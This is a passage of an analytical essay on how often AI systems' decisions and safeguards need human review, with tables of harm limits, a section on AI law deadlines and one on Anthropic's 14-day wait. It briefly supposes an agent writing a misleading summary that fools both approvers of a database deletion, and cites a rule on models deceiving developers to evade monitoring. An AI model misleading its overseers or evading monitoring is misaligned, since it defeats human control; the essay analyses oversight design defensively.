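| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 days | 2 years | 5 months |

Shared causes matter most in the strictest band, because shortening the review interval T reduces the independent part in proportion to T², but the shared part only in proportion to T.

The safeguards around an AI system can also fail silently, so a company can apply this reasoning to them. If an automatic stop breaks once in 1,000 days on average and staff test it every 30 days, it is broken 1.5% of the time. Knight Capital's $2 million limit was not connected to its order router, and one realistic test could have revealed that. A second AI monitor may add little, because AI models often share mistakes. If half of the monitors' failures had a shared cause, adding the second would only halve the chance of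 having no protection.

The numbers do not apply to AI review, because the formulas describe hardware that breaks at random, at a rate engineers know from many similar devices. IEC 61508 treats software mistakes separately, through requirements on how developers design and check their work, because a wrong rule in a program does not wear out. A device also has to meet requirements other than frequent testing to qualify for a band.

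### Four levels of risk

The table applies the harm limit to four kinds of decision. All the inputs are illustrative, and an organisation would have to replace them with its own.

| Decision | Harm while a fault is active | Tolerated harm per fault | Allowed latency | Response time | Longest review interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap and reversible: sorting customers' messages | $200 a day (20,000 messages, 1% wrong, $1 each) | $5,000 | 25 days | 2 days | 23 days |
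| Costly but reversible: refusing refunds | $25,000 a day (10,000 claims, 5% wrong, $50 each) | $10,000 | 9.6 hours | 2 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Hard to reverse: sending payouts | $1.2 million a day (24,000 payouts, 5% wrong, $1,000 each) | $100,000 | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Irreversible: deleting a live database | $5 million in one act | $1 million | none | too late | none: approval first |

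If each review costs $1,000 and there is one fault per 100 days, the square-root rule would set the interval between reviews at 32 days for the messages, 2.8 days for the refunds and about ten hours for the payouts. The harm limit therefore requires more frequent reviews in all three cases, though only slightly more frequent for the messages.

Reviewing payouts every 90 minutes means sixteen reviews a day, including at night. Most organisations would let software do the routine checks and keep a person on call. The 30-minute response then depends on that person having permission to stop the payouts without asking a manager first.

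### If the inputs are wrong

Nobody knows the error rate p or the cost s of a fault that has not yet appeared. An organisation can look at its past faults, but only the ones it found. The next table shows how the intervals change if the daily harm differs from the plan. The daily harm would be a hundred times as high as planned if p and s were each ten times as high as expected.

| Decision | A tenth of the planned harm | As planned | Ten times | A hundred times |
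| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting messages | 248 days | 23 days | 12 hours | none |
| Refusing refunds | 3.9 days | 7.6 hours | none | none |
| Sending payouts | 19.5 hours | 90 minutes | none | none |

"None" means that the harm during the response alone exceeds the limit. Only the messages still have a workable interval after a tenfold error, and nothing does after a hundredfold error. The table of risk levels is therefore a poor basis for a promise about the worst case.

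The square-root rule is less sensitive to such errors. If the true harm is ten times the estimate, the review interval is about three times too long, and the average cost is 74% higher than at the best interval. The fault rate is also uncertain, and a period with no faults found is weaker evidence of a low rate than managers may think. By the rule of three, 300 such days rule out only rates above one fault per 100 days, and only if the reviews would have found the faults.

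The organisation can reduce its dependence on p by continuously checking a share of decisions. In the earlier harm formula, p then affects only the harm during the response. An alarm that counts errors does not protect against a mistake in s, because it counts a $500 error the same as a $50 one. The shop can instead cap s by sending every claim above $50 to an employee.

Capping s lets the shop plan for the worst value of p, which is 1. If the assistant refuses all 10,000 claims and all are valid, customers lose $500,000 a day and reach the $10,000 limit in 29 minutes, before a two-hour response could end. If a new version handles only 10% of claims, reaching the limit takes 4.8 hours. Allowing two hours for the response, the shop can review the new version every 2.8 hours and stay within the limit without predicting the fault, provided reviewers recognise the fault when they see it. They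 should easily recognise one that makes the assistant refuse every claim.

### When approval has to come first

Review after the action cannot keep harm within the limit if a single act can cost more than B. It also fails if the harm during the response, λpsτ, already reaches B. In that second case, an organisation can often avoid approving every decision by limiting speed or exposure. The harm limit gives the largest share of decisions that a version may handle:

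f ≤ B/[λps(T + τ)].

Suppose a payout fault might do ten times the planned harm, or $500,000 an hour. With reviews every 30 minutes and a 30-minute response, a new version could handle 20% of payouts and keep the harm within $100,000. If the company can cancel payouts before they leave, it could instead hold each one for two hours. Reviews every 90 minutes and a 30-minute response would be just quick enough to stop the first bad payout, if reviewers recognise the fault.

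Neither method helps with the database, where one wrong deletion does five times the tolerated harm. Someone has to approve each deletion beforehand, and even then some wrong ones can get through. Suppose two people must approve each deletion, and each misses 5% of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, both approve one wrong deletion in 400 on average. If a fifth of the misses have a shared cause, such as a misleading summary that the agent wrote for both of them, they both approve about one in 86.

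If that is still too many, the organisation has to remove the agent's permission to delete the database, which prevents the deletion even when every monitor misses the same error. Lonkar treats tool permissions, spending ceilings and required approvals as mandatory checks, so a revised agent that fails one is not adopted however well it performs. Where a violation would be unacceptable, Lonkar would not rely on a trained classifier alone to prevent it.

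### What the law requires

The deadlines in AI laws that resemble review intervals are mostly reporting deadlines, which limit how long a company may wait to tell the authorities about a fault it has found. A review interval instead limits how long a fault can continue before someone checks for it.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
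| EU AI Act, serious incidents | the provider becomes aware of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 53, critical safety incidents | the developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | in force since 1 January 2026 |
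| SB 53, summaries of risks from internal use | the calendar | every three months, or another reasonable schedule | in force |
| SB 53, review of the safety framework | the calendar | at least once a year | in force |

The European incident deadlines apply to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU postponed its main requirements for these systems in 2026, and that the new date depends on the type of system. The date is December 2027 for systems used in eight listed areas, including education and access to credit, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. It is August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. The European Parliament's official timeline, *AI Act* (2025), gives 2028 as the year when the whole Act takes effect.

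The refund shop would probably have no such deadline even then. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies a customer-service agent that processes refunds as high-risk only if it is tied to credit or insurance decisions. Otherwise the shop mainly has to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, a duty that has applied since 2 August 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of very large models, defined by the computing power used in training. The incidents they must report include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even when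 no one has been hurt.

Both laws count the reporting deadline from discovery, so neither limits the oversight latency. If a fault cost customers $25,000 a day and went unnoticed for 60 days, they would lose $1.5 million, and a company with a 15-day deadline could still comply by reporting on day 75. Using 15 days as the review interval would also be a mistake, because the same fault could cost customers $375,000 between two reviews.

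Quick reporting can still shorten the delay at other companies with the same fault, if it warns them. SB 53 does little to ensure that such warnings reach them. It exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes the public output as anonymised annual summaries, beginning in 2027. A company that relied on those summaries could wait a year to learn of a fault that a competitor reported within 15 days.

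The two calendar rules in SB 53 are closer to review intervals, but they apply to risk assessments and written procedures rather than to a model's individual decisions. A quarterly summary might show that a company's monitoring is weak, but it would come far too late to limit the losses from the refund fault, which would reach about $2.3 million in three months.

New York and Illinois have also enacted incident reporting requirements for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

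### Anthropic's 14-day wait

A waiting period holds back a use of AI for a fixed time, whether or not anyone has found a fault. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a waiting period as part of a framework for AI legislation. The aim is to prevent AI models from building their own successors without human understanding. As an experiment, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research to improve the capabilities of future models until 14 days after training ends.

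Amodei recommended that the industry initially wait 60 to 90 days, a period an agency could extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

The harm that worries Amodei could compound, because each model would help to build a stronger one. A wait before each step slows the whole sequence. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of models before people lose control. A 14-day wait for each gives a total delay of 84 days, which Häggström considers hopelessly short. This calculation assumes that no progress happens during the waits, although older models can continue the research.

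Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model instead. In the model, applying Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that the 14-day wait would slow progress only slightly. Lifland also sees some value in practising the method.

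A wait before a model influences its successors can also give reviewers time to find faults, and how much this helps depends on how quickly their tests work. Suppose the tests need 14 days on average to reveal a given fault, with the same chance of success each day. They would then reveal 63% of faults during a 14-day wait and nearly 99% during a 60-day wait. If the tests need 60 days on average, the figures fall to 21% and 63%. Anthropic has not published this average, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer. The wait also delays only the model's influence on its successors, so if Anthropic's staff use the model for other work during those 14 days, a fault can do harm there from the first day.
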